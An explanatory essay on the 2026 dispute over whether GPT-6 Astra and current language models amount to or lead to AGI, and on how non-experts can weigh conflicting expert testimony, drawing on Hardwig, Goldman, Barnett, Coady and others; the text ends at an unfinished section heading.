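# Expert and lay credibility in the debate over whether current AI leads to AGI

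## What is the dispute, and who takes part in it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, unlike earlier AI built for a single task, such as playing chess. Several companies have made AGI their goal. People disagree over whether the systems these companies sell today are on the path to it, and they argue almost as much about who understands the technology, who has a financial stake in the answer, and whose opinion deserves consideration.

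On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released a new model, GPT-6 Astra. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that when reporters asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, the company's president, Greg Brockman, answered "I think it might be about this model", and that he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on the social network X that "AGI has arrived". Several academics and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that it had not, or that nobody could tell.

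### The claims of September 2026

Brockman's claim was more tentative than the headlines. He said "I think we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", an answer that Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, found flippant. He also told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, and other reporters that he had expected AGI to come in one big moment, but it had come in bits and pieces. He was even vaguer before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he said the model that crosses most people's threshold might be the one before Astra, Astra itself, or the next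 one. As recently as April, he had put himself at "70 to 80% there", a remark that opens Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*.

Huang declared without hedging in a September post that AGI had arrived. In March he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman "I think we've achieved AGI", but Fridman had defined AGI as an AI that could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Few AI researchers accept that definition, as Fortune (2026) noted at the time. Roytburg (2026) observed in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that the September post did not mention the billion-dollar company, and the post offered no other definition. Nvidia had also invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). The investment is a reason to check Huang's claim, though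 it does not make the claim false.

Marcus, who has criticised the AI industry's methods for years, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* by Forrester, a research consultancy. Forrester thought Huang's post was closer to marketing than measurement, but concluded that Astra meets Forrester's own definition of AGI. Marcus himself wrote in early notes that reports about the model suggested "a genuine advance"; gleem quoted these notes in *On Progress Toward AGI*, a thread on Physics Forums.

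Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, also does not believe Astra has achieved AGI, but her reason is that the concept has no definition stable enough to measure anything against. Both spoke to Information Age for *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). If Johnson is right, neither Walsh's confident "no" nor Huang's "yes" can be checked against a stable definition. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

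The most careful reply came on 10 September from the AGI Society, an association of researchers with its own conference and journal. The Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) states that neither executive specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. The Next Web reported that Brockman was using OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". But he gave no definition in the remarks the press quoted, so the Society's point seems to stand.

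The Society then compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. These range from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, to Nils Nilsson's employment test, which measures how many human jobs a machine can do acceptably. Astra's results were uneven. OpenAI reported that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line. Nobody had tested Astra on some of the proposed dimensions. The Society also warned against pooling the achievements of different models. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but a stronger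 internal model found the proof and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it.

### Two scores for one model

Most of the argument was about one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize. It puts a system into small turn-based games without instructions. The system has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan its moves. People can solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

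The difference comes from the harness, the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what it remembers between steps. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same bare interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second harness, a "provider adapter", uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to compress long histories. The adapter affected the score more than reasoning effort did. As The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra still scored 96.7% through the adapter with reasoning effort set to none. Much of the press, including The Next Web, had compared Astra's 99.9% through the adapter with the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model scored on the standard harness. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very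 large increase over 7.8%.

Both of Astra's scores are sound. The 62.7% is the one to use when comparing models from different companies, while the 99.9% can fairly be quoted to show what an assembled system can do with features open to any developer. With the adapter, Astra also needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize admits that it had expected such efficiency to keep separating people from machines. It nonetheless wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games are closed and deterministic, unlike the world. It had said the same when it launched the test, before any model did well, so it did not change its standard in response to Astra's results.

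Top scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark rose quickly in 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from that spring, reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two of the leading models at the time. By mid-November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, while several other new models still scored under 6%.

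### How these systems work

Astra comes from a line of large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, essentially a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, or weights. Developers train it to predict each next word in a text (strictly, each next fragment of a word). The network assigns a probability to every candidate, and the penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave the true next word. The penalty is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. A procedure then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and the developers repeat this over trillions of words.

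Predicting the next word well takes more than grammar. To finish "at sea level, water boils at", the network needs a fact, and to finish a worked sum, it helps to be able to add. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues from this that next-word prediction is a special task that opens the way to an unlimited range of others. Musser sets out the case in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Other researchers deny that prediction can take a system all the way to AGI.

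Prediction is only the first stage, called pretraining. In reinforcement learning, developers let the model attempt tasks, such as mathematics problems with checkable answers, and adjust the weights to make successful attempts more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (work on making a model do what people intend) as the research behind the model.

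To turn an LLM into an agent, a developer puts it in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a search, a piece of code or a mouse click. The harness carries out the action and feeds back the result, and the model writes the next action. The weights normally stay fixed throughout, so whatever the agent learns while working has to go into its notes or its running record of the conversation. Brockman told Stratechery that this simple technique "goes unreasonably far".

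Scaling means improving AI with more computing power, more data and larger models, without a fundamentally new method. Astra was a big step of this kind, OpenAI's first pretraining run on more than 100,000 GPUs (specialised chips). The field has been divided for years over whether scaling is enough to reach AGI. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) wrote that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. Fourteen months later, in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said the opposite about text models: "it is going to go to AGI".

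The two men may not mean the same thing by the methods they are arguing over. An architecture is the design of a network, including how information flows through it. Nearly all LLMs use the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and in which each word can draw on all the words before it. Making a transformer bigger is scaling. Most people would consider a network something new if it kept changing its own weights as it gained experience, or if it had a separate built-in part for handling explicit rules and symbols, which Marcus has long recommended. Reinforcement learning, tools and note-taking fall between these, and people classify them to suit their case. In the ARC games, Astra wrote itself compact, code-like notes about objects and rules. Marcus called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product works with symbolic models of the world. A believer in scaling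 could reply that the network learned to do this in training, with no symbolic part built in. OpenAI has not published Astra's architecture, so outsiders cannot tell who is right, and Brockman regards the question of "a transformer or something else" as a detail. A prediction that "LLMs will" or "will not" reach AGI therefore means little until the person making it says which additions still count as an LLM.

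### Definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Johnson objects that markets and institutions decide what is economically valuable, and that the definition leaves out care and ethical judgement. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as AI with the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts test batteries that psychologists use on people and combines the results into a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% is AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Agüera y Arcas thinks generality alone is enough. He considers the first language models general, though feeble, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at a narrow task. In 2023 he and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced that AGI was already here.

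People could agree on everything GPT-5 did and still disagree about whether it was AGI, because they defined AGI differently. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in the autumn of 2025, met Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard, since it could attempt almost any request a user could put into words and was stronger than the models they had in mind. It did not meet the standard of *A Definition of AGI*, because AI systems of that date could solve only about half of the tests, many of which were easy for people.

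*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) sorts existing definitions of AGI by their assumptions, some of which are easy to miss. Some definitions include physical work. The coffee test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, for example, requires a machine to enter an average American home and make coffee. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" leaves out physical tasks and grades systems on breadth and performance. Some definitions consider only what a system achieves, while others consider whether it does so by human-like processes. *Unsocial Intelligence* argues that the word "intelligence" both describes behaviour and praises it, so every definition includes a judgement about which abilities are worth having. Some definitions can still be better than others. *A Definition of AGI* at least specifies what result would show that a system meets it.

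Both camps are accused of moving the boundary for AGI. Musser says the field used to redraw it after every advance so that machines still fell short, and that the leading companies are now trying to erase it. Forrester complains that Marcus helped to develop a published definition of AGI and then turned to a harder list, the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. Success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester has a point about one of the tasks, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which hardly any educated adult could do.

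### Four questions in one

Much of the quarrel comes from running together questions that have separate answers:

- Is AGI possible at all?
- Are current methods enough to reach it?
- When will it arrive?
- What will it do to society?

Ben Goertzel, who was already working on AGI when the idea could make a researcher look like a crank, is sure that machines will surpass people because he sees no sign that humans are the peak of intelligence. But he has doubts about present systems, and finds that Astra, which he uses, lacks a creative spark. Marcus holds a similar position, since campaigning for a better method would make little sense if he thought no method could work. Critics of LLMs need not expect a long wait for AGI, because somebody could find the missing method next year. Forrester says that AGI is already here but barely competent, which would mean that the milestone can pass without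 much upheaval.

People often use evidence about one question to answer another. A large gain on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence about what current methods can do, but it reveals very little about wages or growth. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a paper by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus that predates Astra, criticizes a narrower inference of this kind, from high benchmark scores to flexibility in the real world. The economist Basil Halperin looks at interest rates instead. He reasons that each extra percentage point of economic growth should add about a point to real interest rates, so if investors believed in AI-driven growth of 10%, real rates would be near 10%. They have risen three to four points since 2021, only partly because of AI spending, and they hardly moved when Astra was released. Halperin told Roytburg that he expects the next five years to resemble the dot-com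 boom, "but twice as fast and twice as hard". His argument uses investors' beliefs to assess timing and economic effects, and has no bearing on whether a transformer can reason.

On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution. He argued that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, a concern that does not depend on what counts as AGI.

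### The participants

Academic AI researchers such as Walsh know how the methods work and have no product to sell, but they usually see a new model when the public does. The insiders in this debate work at the firms building the most advanced models and see unpublished results months earlier. They include Brockman, Pachocki and Agüera y Arcas, who do not all agree. Huang fits this group less well because he heads a supplier.

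Cognitive scientists and linguists study human intelligence, the only kind that everyone accepts as general. People who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess, which suggests that language and reasoning are separate faculties in humans. Agüera y Arcas answers that LLMs don't separate the two so cleanly, so the comparison may not apply to them. Marcus comes from this group, though he also founded a machine-learning company that Uber bought.

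Professional forecasters estimate how likely events are to happen by specific dates. Some of them, called superforecasters, have a measured record of unusual accuracy but know no more about neural networks than other well-read people. Philosophers work on what "intelligence" means and whether a machine could have it. Journalists report most of the dispute to the public and sometimes add evidence of their own. For example, Forlini, a reporter at Fortune, compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that the company had altered five of the published figures.

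Members of the public take part as voters, customers and employees, and pollsters have surveyed their opinions many times. Most are lay people, which here means people without research training or work experience in AI, even if they are experts in something else. Halperin, for example, is an authority on interest rates but a lay person on transformers, so whether his opinion on AGI is an expert one depends on which of the four questions he is answering.

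## How can someone who is not an expert tell which experts to believe?

Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never read the studies. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists this among many beliefs that he, a philosopher, held without having the evidence, and argues that such beliefs can still be rational. If a person has good reasons to think that someone else has properly done the research needed to establish a claim, that is a good reason to believe the claim. Hardwig thinks that denying this leads to the odd conclusion that growing knowledge makes everybody's beliefs less rational, because the more a society knows, the less of it any one member can check.

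Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Many of the authors did not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper.

Hardwig concludes that a lay person should normally defer to an acknowledged expert, even when their own objection still seems good. He makes an exception when there is evidence that the expert is biased, lying or giving in to pressure from colleagues. Challenging an expert on these grounds is more legitimate for a lay person than for a fellow expert, who can test the argument itself. When even the best experts disagree, Hardwig thinks a lay person should suspend judgement or admit to choosing on grounds that are not rational.

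Taken literally, Hardwig's rule means that most people should have no opinion on whether large language models lead to AGI, but the rule may not apply here. He defines an expert as someone who has made a sustained inquiry, and expects that person to be right more often only where inquiry is an effective way to settle the question. Years of training neural networks teach people how to train them, but the two camps disagree partly about whether that experience also teaches people what the method will eventually achieve.

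Alvin Goldman, another philosopher, thought lay people could do better than suspend judgement. In *Experts* (Goldman 2001), he asks how a novice can be justified in trusting one expert over a rival without becoming an expert. When two experts contradict each other, it doesn't help to hold, as some philosophers do, that we may accept whatever people tell us unless we have a reason not to. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

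### Following the arguments

Goldman calls a statement "esoteric" if only specialists can tell whether it is true, and "exoteric" if a novice can tell too. Anyone with a chatbot account can test a critic's claim that the chatbot cannot solve a certain puzzle, but hardly anyone outside the field can check an engineer's claim that reinforcement learning has changed how a network represents objects. Experts' arguments consist largely of esoteric statements, so a novice can seldom judge them directly.

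A novice can still compare how two experts answer each other's objections. If one answers them all and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows the subject better. Goldman regards this as a real but inconclusive sign. Quick, smooth answers are a much weaker sign, because coaching and practice can produce them without deeper knowledge.

This method works badly for AGI because the two sides are often arguing about different claims. Marcus's complaint that Huang had not defined AGI was fair, but it did not settle what Astra can do. Some of the evidence is also private. Critics cannot answer a point about Astra's unpublished design, so their silence is not evidence of how much they know. The method works best on narrow disputes, where one side has said exactly what a model will fail to do and readers can see whether it fails.

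### Counting experts

Agreement among most experts seems like a natural reason to side with them, but how strong a reason it is depends on how they came to agree. Simple arithmetic shows how much difference this makes.

Suppose a claim has even odds of being true, and an expert is three times as likely to assert it if it is true as if it is false. Under Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, the expert's assertion triples the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If two more equally reliable experts reach the same view independently, each triples the odds again, bringing them to 27 to 1, or about 96%. If they merely repeat the first expert, the odds stay at 3 to 1.

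Goldman proves the general point. Call the claim H, and let X and Y stand for two experts' each asserting it. The strength of their joint testimony is

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not-H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not-H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not-H)]

where P(X | H) means the probability that X asserts the claim if it is true. The last bracket is what the second expert adds. For a guru's devoted follower, both probabilities in it are 1, because the follower agrees with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong. The bracket equals 1 and changes nothing. The follower need not even be perfectly loyal. If he would repeat the guru's view 80% of the time when it is true and 80% of the time when it is false, the bracket still equals 1. His agreement counts only if he is likelier to agree with the guru's truths than with the guru's mistakes.

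The table adds two cases to the basic example. In one, a colleague always endorses the first expert's true claims and rejects half of the false ones. In the other, a majority that repeats one source disagrees with a smaller group of independent experts.

| Who has spoken | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One expert in favour | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Three independent experts in favour | 27 to 1 | 96% |
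| Three in favour, two of them repeating the first | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| One in favour, plus a colleague who catches half of the first one's errors | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Three in favour who share one source, two independent experts against | 1 to 3 | 25% |

In the last row, the majority is probably wrong. Goldman likewise would not advise a novice to side with creationists, even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

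Experts can also depend on one another without ever having met. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines millions of people who judge the sex of chickens by the birds' strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. If they all say that a certain chicken is male, their verdict deserves 90% confidence, the same as one person's, even if each of them discovered the method alone. According to Barnett, a second opinion adds no evidence if you could have predicted it with certainty once you knew the first.

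Barnett's test matters for AGI because many people in the debate draw on the same material. If a hundred researchers extend the same benchmark chart into the future, their agreement provides little more evidence than the chart alone. The same applies to a hundred sceptics who have all read the same essay about the limits of next-word prediction. Before counting the people on either side, a reader would need to know how many different lines of evidence or argument led to their shared conclusion.

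Agreement between experts counts for more when they have different backgrounds. In *The Value of Independence between Experts*, Wright (2024) distinguishes making up one's own mind from having a different perspective. Ten identical experts who decide separately are rather like one expert who checks the same evidence ten times. Experts with different skills can catch different errors, and they may do even better if they talk to each other, since each may be able to rule out an explanation that the other could not. On this view, if a cognitive scientist and an engineer both concluded that current methods were enough for AGI, their agreement would be stronger evidence than agreement between two engineers from the same team.

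The arithmetic also relies on an assumed figure of three, however the experts are counted. Nobody has measured how much more likely AI researchers are to say that current methods lead to AGI if it is true than if it is false. If they are about equally likely to say so either way, even independent experts add little evidence.

### Does a follower's opinion count?

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle that an opinion wholly dependent on someone else's adds nothing, because followers choose whom to follow and may choose well. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, describe his example, in which sensible people who know a weather forecaster's record all repeat the forecast. They may be bad at meteorology but good at judging meteorologists. Coady calls this ability meta-expertise, and it makes their agreement a reason for more confidence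 in the forecast.

Coady applies the idea to climate change, in a book that Alexandra (2014) reviewed. He argues that even if most climate scientists accepted human-caused warming on the word of a few colleagues, a lay person should still side with the majority, because climate scientists can tell who in their field is competent. Alexandra finds this persuasive.

Jennifer Lackey objected to the principle in 2013 on related grounds. She distinguished followers who think about whether their source is reliable from those who just parrot it. Barnett replies with the example of a student, Chad, who copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If Chad first considered whether Beth is good at logic and decided that she is, his opinion of her is evidence for her answer. It would have been equally good evidence if he had fallen ill and missed the exam. Once we know his opinion, and know that he copies without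 checking, the copied answer adds no further evidence.

Barnett's reply seems right, but Coady and Lackey still have an important practical point. Real followers are seldom clones, so it matters why they chose their leader. An engineer who repeats a laboratory chief's forecast because the chief's last five forecasts came true is passing on useful information. Another engineer may repeat it because everyone at a conference was saying it. Coady himself discusses what economists call information cascades, in which people who decide one after another copy earlier choices and disregard what they know themselves, so the later choices provide almost no evidence, however many there are.

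It is also easier to judge experts on climate than on AGI. Climate scientists largely agree about the cause of warming, and they publish the evidence for others to examine. AI researchers disagree about whether current AI leads to AGI, and companies keep some of the most relevant results private. An AI researcher can probably tell who is good at building models, but it is harder to tell who is good at predicting AGI, because it is unclear what would count as a past success.

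### Credentials, interests and records

Credentials are also appraisals, since a university that awards a doctorate certifies that the holder has mastered a field's methods and accepts its basic facts. Goldman concludes that credentials rest on agreement with the people who award them, so any mistake those people share makes the credentials less reliable. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the real expertise of mental health professionals was very doubtful despite their qualifications.

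A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that someone understands how networks learn. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because critics dispute whether the field's methods are adequate. A degree in linguistics or psychology has the same limitation, since knowledge of human language or thought doesn't settle whether a machine must work in the same way. No university awards a qualification in predicting AGI, and nobody has a track record that would qualify them to judge who is good at it.

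Goldman recommends common sense in judging experts' interests. He says a novice should trust the rival if there is excellent evidence that one expert is biased, none that the rival is, and nothing else separates them. He cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. A whole field can also share a bias, for instance when researchers exaggerate their results to outsiders to attract funding. That is much harder for a novice to detect, because the other experts a novice might consult have the same bias.

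In the AGI debate, bias is rarely confined to one side. Company executives have money at stake. Academics compete with companies for funds and recognition, and a critic who has predicted failure for years has a reputation to protect. A reader can allow for these biases without dismissing anyone by using the arithmetic from the previous example. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an executive would say AGI is near if it is, and an 80% chance if it is not. Hearing the executive say so should raise a reader's estimate that AGI is near from 50% to only about 53%. Hearing the same executive say that AGI is *not* near, against their own interest, is much more informative. That statement is twice as likely if AGI is not near, so it should lower the reader's estimate from 50% to about 33%.

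The same holds for sceptics like Marcus. Readers can learn more from his guarded early praise for Astra than from another sceptical remark, because he would have been less likely to praise the model if it were not a real advance.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice who cannot judge an expert's claims when they are made can sometimes check them later, because "esoteric" statements, which only specialists can assess, can become "exoteric", or checkable by anyone. In 2000, only a specialist could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. An expert who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have some knowledge that others lack, and a novice can recognise this without learning any astronomy. Luck is a poor explanation for success when a question has many possible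 answers, such as how to land a spacecraft on the moon.

Unlike an eclipse, AGI has no agreed sign that it has happened. As of September 2026, Huang said it had arrived and Walsh said it had not. A forecast of AGI can therefore be tested only if the forecaster says beforehand what would count. More modest forecasts, such as a score on a named test by a certain date, are easier to check, and several people in the debate have made enough of them to compare. But someone who is excellent at predicting next year's test scores may still be wrong about what those scores will lead to.

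### What people without credentials can know

Goldman's novice starts with no usable knowledge of the subject, but many people without scientific credentials know something relevant. Two cases from the sociology of science illustrate this.

Brian Wynne studied the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, after rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto their hills in 1986. Government scientists restricted the sale of sheep and expected the contamination to fall within weeks, because they relied on how caesium behaves in clay soils. In the acid, peaty soils of the hills, the grass kept taking up the caesium, and restrictions on some farms lasted for decades. The scientists also fenced sheep into small plots to test whether spreading a mineral on the ground would reduce the contamination. The farmers warned that penned hill sheep would lose condition and spoil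 the results, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment.

Steven Epstein studied AIDS activists in the United States in the 1980s and 1990s. Many were patients or their friends, and they taught themselves enough virology and statistics to argue with the researchers who ran drug trials. They also knew how patients behaved. Some desperate participants shared their pills, so those on a placebo received some of the drug, and others secretly took additional medicines. A trial that looked rigorous could therefore give misleading results. The activists pressed for designs that patients would follow, and some researchers came to agree with them.

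In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans re-examine the sheep farmers and several other cases, and ask how far participation in technical decisions should extend beyond certified scientists. They distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss it competently with the people who do. The farmers had contributory expertise in hill farming, although no institution had certified it. The activists acquired interactional expertise in medical research and brought their own experience as patients. Neither group had special insight merely because its members were ordinary citizens.

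Collins and Evans later described their theory as an argument against both excessive reliance on science and unrestrained suspicion of experts. Applying it to the AGI debate means looking at what each person has worked on. The engineers who train frontier models have contributory expertise in machine learning. A journalist or philosopher who has spent years talking to them may have interactional expertise. That is enough to spot a confused argument or ask a good question, but not to run the experiment that would answer it.

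A bookkeeper or a nurse who uses AI agents every day may know better than the engineers what the job involves and which parts the agent gets wrong. This matters for OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to most economically valuable work. A test designer who has never closed a company's accounts can easily leave out the part that takes an experienced bookkeeper's judgement. But while the bookkeeper can show that today's agent fails at a task, that doesn't establish that a larger model or a different training method would fail too.

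### Whose field is the future of AI?

Ballantyne (2019) uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts passing judgement on matters outside their own field. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, the great chemist who made strong claims about the benefits of vitamin C. Pauling's reputation gave those claims more influence than his knowledge of nutrition justified. Ballantyne thinks that trespassing is widespread in an age of interdisciplinary research, and that recognising this should make experts more modest.

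Outsiders can sometimes criticize an argument without trespassing. Ballantyne points out that Socrates didn't need to know people's subjects to show that they overestimated their knowledge, because he could draw contradictions out of what they said. Similarly, someone who has never trained a model may fairly point out that a speaker has used two definitions of AGI in one argument.

The harder cases are questions that need the evidence and skills of several fields, which Ballantyne calls hybridized questions. Many questions about the future of AI are of this kind. Whether current methods are enough for AGI depends on machine learning, but also on what general intelligence requires, which psychologists and philosophers have studied for longer. When AGI might arrive depends on the supply of chips, electricity and money as well as on research. Its effects on wages are a question for economists.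 A computer scientist who predicts mass unemployment is therefore trespassing as much as an economist who declares that transformers cannot reason. But if experts had to stay within their own fields, nobody could answer the whole question.

For this reason it seems wrong to dismiss experts just because they trespass on another field. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that experts can justify trespassing more often than most philosophers have recognised. Trespassers need relevant skills and evidence, and must know how and to whom to defer, which includes taking the other field's opinions and debates very seriously. An economist can defer in this way by taking the range of AI researchers' views as given and working out what each would mean for growth. An AI researcher can do so by asking economists what happened to employment after earlier kinds of automation.

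*Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, objects that Ballantyne never shows that trespassing does more harm than good. The objection has some force in a field as new as this one, where an outsider may see an assumption that insiders have stopped noticing. And if careful specialists decline to discuss AGI because it is only partly their subject, the public will hear mainly from people with fewer scruples. *Some thoughts about epistemic hiding* (2022), a philosophy teacher's blog post about Ballantyne's paper, raises the question of whether experts have a duty to speak on matters within their field.

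### When experience makes judgement reliable

Experts are not equally good at everything, even within their own field. *Competence in Experts* (1992), by the psychologist James Shanteau, compared the occupations that researchers had studied and found that astronomers, livestock judges and accountants generally performed well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers generally performed badly. Shanteau attributed much of the difference to their tasks. People become competent when they face similar problems repeatedly, when what they judge is fairly stable, and when they find out whether they were right.

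Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in human judgement, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the environment contains regular patterns and the expert has had a long opportunity to learn them, with prompt and clear feedback. Otherwise, experience may produce confidence without skill, and they warned that people's confidence in their intuitions is a poor guide to whether they are right. They also noted that a professional may have real skill in some parts of a job and none in others, without realising which are which.

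Several judgements about AI meet both conditions quite well. An engineer who has watched hundreds of training runs can learn to recognise one that is going wrong, because the outcome appears within hours or weeks. People who test models for a living quickly learn which kinds of question models get wrong, although each new model makes some of that knowledge obsolete.

Predicting how soon models will pass a particular test is harder because the feedback takes months or years, and the methods change in the meantime. ARC Prize misjudged how efficiently a model would soon play its games, even though it knew them better than anyone.

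Judgements about whether current methods will lead to AGI meet neither condition. Nobody has watched a series of technologies either become AGI or fall short of it, so nobody has had the chance to learn the signs. Predictions of an exact date have the same problem. A researcher with excellent intuitions about the next experiment may therefore feel just as sure of untested intuitions about the next decade. This applies to sceptics too. A cognitive scientist gets regular feedback on experiments with people, but very little on whether lacking a human ability will stop a machine from reaching AGI.

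A well-tested theory can also make an expert's predictions reliable, even without feedback from similar cases. Astronomers can predict an eclipse a century ahead because they have such a theory of how the moon and the planets move, and they don't need to have seen a similar eclipse before. An expert on AGI could likewise earn trust with a theory that connected computing power, data and training methods to general intelligence, and that had already passed demanding tests. Researchers have found regular relations between the size of a training run and how well a model predicts text, but no such theory yet connects better text prediction to AGI.

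### Questions to ask about an appeal to authority

An appeal to authority supports a claim by citing who believes it. Logic textbooks often list it among the fallacies, but Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who studied everyday argument, considered it a reasonable form of argument that is open to challenge. In *Appeal to Expert Opinion* (1997) he proposed six critical questions. A bad answer to one of them does not show that the expert's claim is false, but it does weaken the support that the expert's name provides. Here they are, adapted to claims about AGI:

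- How credible is this person as an expert? Look at what the person has studied or built. Fame, wealth and a senior position are poor substitutes.
- Is the claim in the person's own field? Split it up if necessary. "Scaling will bring AGI by 2030 and end most office work" combines machine learning, forecasting and economics.
- What exactly did the person say? Find the original words, the definition of AGI and any date or probability. They may be more tentative than the headlines, as Brockman's were.
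- Is the person trustworthy? Check for money, loyalties and a public position to defend, then ask how likely the person would have been to say the same thing if it were false.
- Do other experts agree? If they do, find out whether they reached the conclusion by separate routes. If they don't, find out whether they disagree about the evidence or only about the meaning of AGI.
- What evidence is the claim based on? See whether outsiders can examine it. If the evidence is secret, ask what the person expects everyone to be able to observe, and by when.

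## Does knowing how a language model works tell you whether it leads to AGI?

Nothing researchers know about how LLMs are built implies, on its own, that the method will or will not reach AGI. Technical knowledge is most useful for catching arguments based on a wrong or outdated picture of these systems, and people on both sides have made such arguments.

"Knowing how AI works" can also mean several things. An engineer who has read every line of a model's training code may know little about what happens inside the trained network, and even less about how accountants use it. The table lists the questions that each kind of knowledge helps to answer.

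| Knowledge of | Example | What it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | What the training rewards | Very little alone, though it shows whether a description of the method is accurate |
| A model's internals | Whether the network keeps track of grammar, or of the state of a game | Whether current methods are enough |
| Measured abilities | How well a model plays games it has never seen | Whether current methods are enough and, if researchers follow the results for years, when AGI might arrive |
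| Economic adoption | How much faster programmers work with AI | What AI will do to society |

None of this is strong evidence about whether AGI is possible at all, because the limits of one method may not apply to machines built in other ways.

Even people who use AI all day can misjudge its economic effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes a trial by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now obsolete, but the result is a good reason to measure AI's effects rather than rely on users' impressions.

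### "It only predicts the next word"

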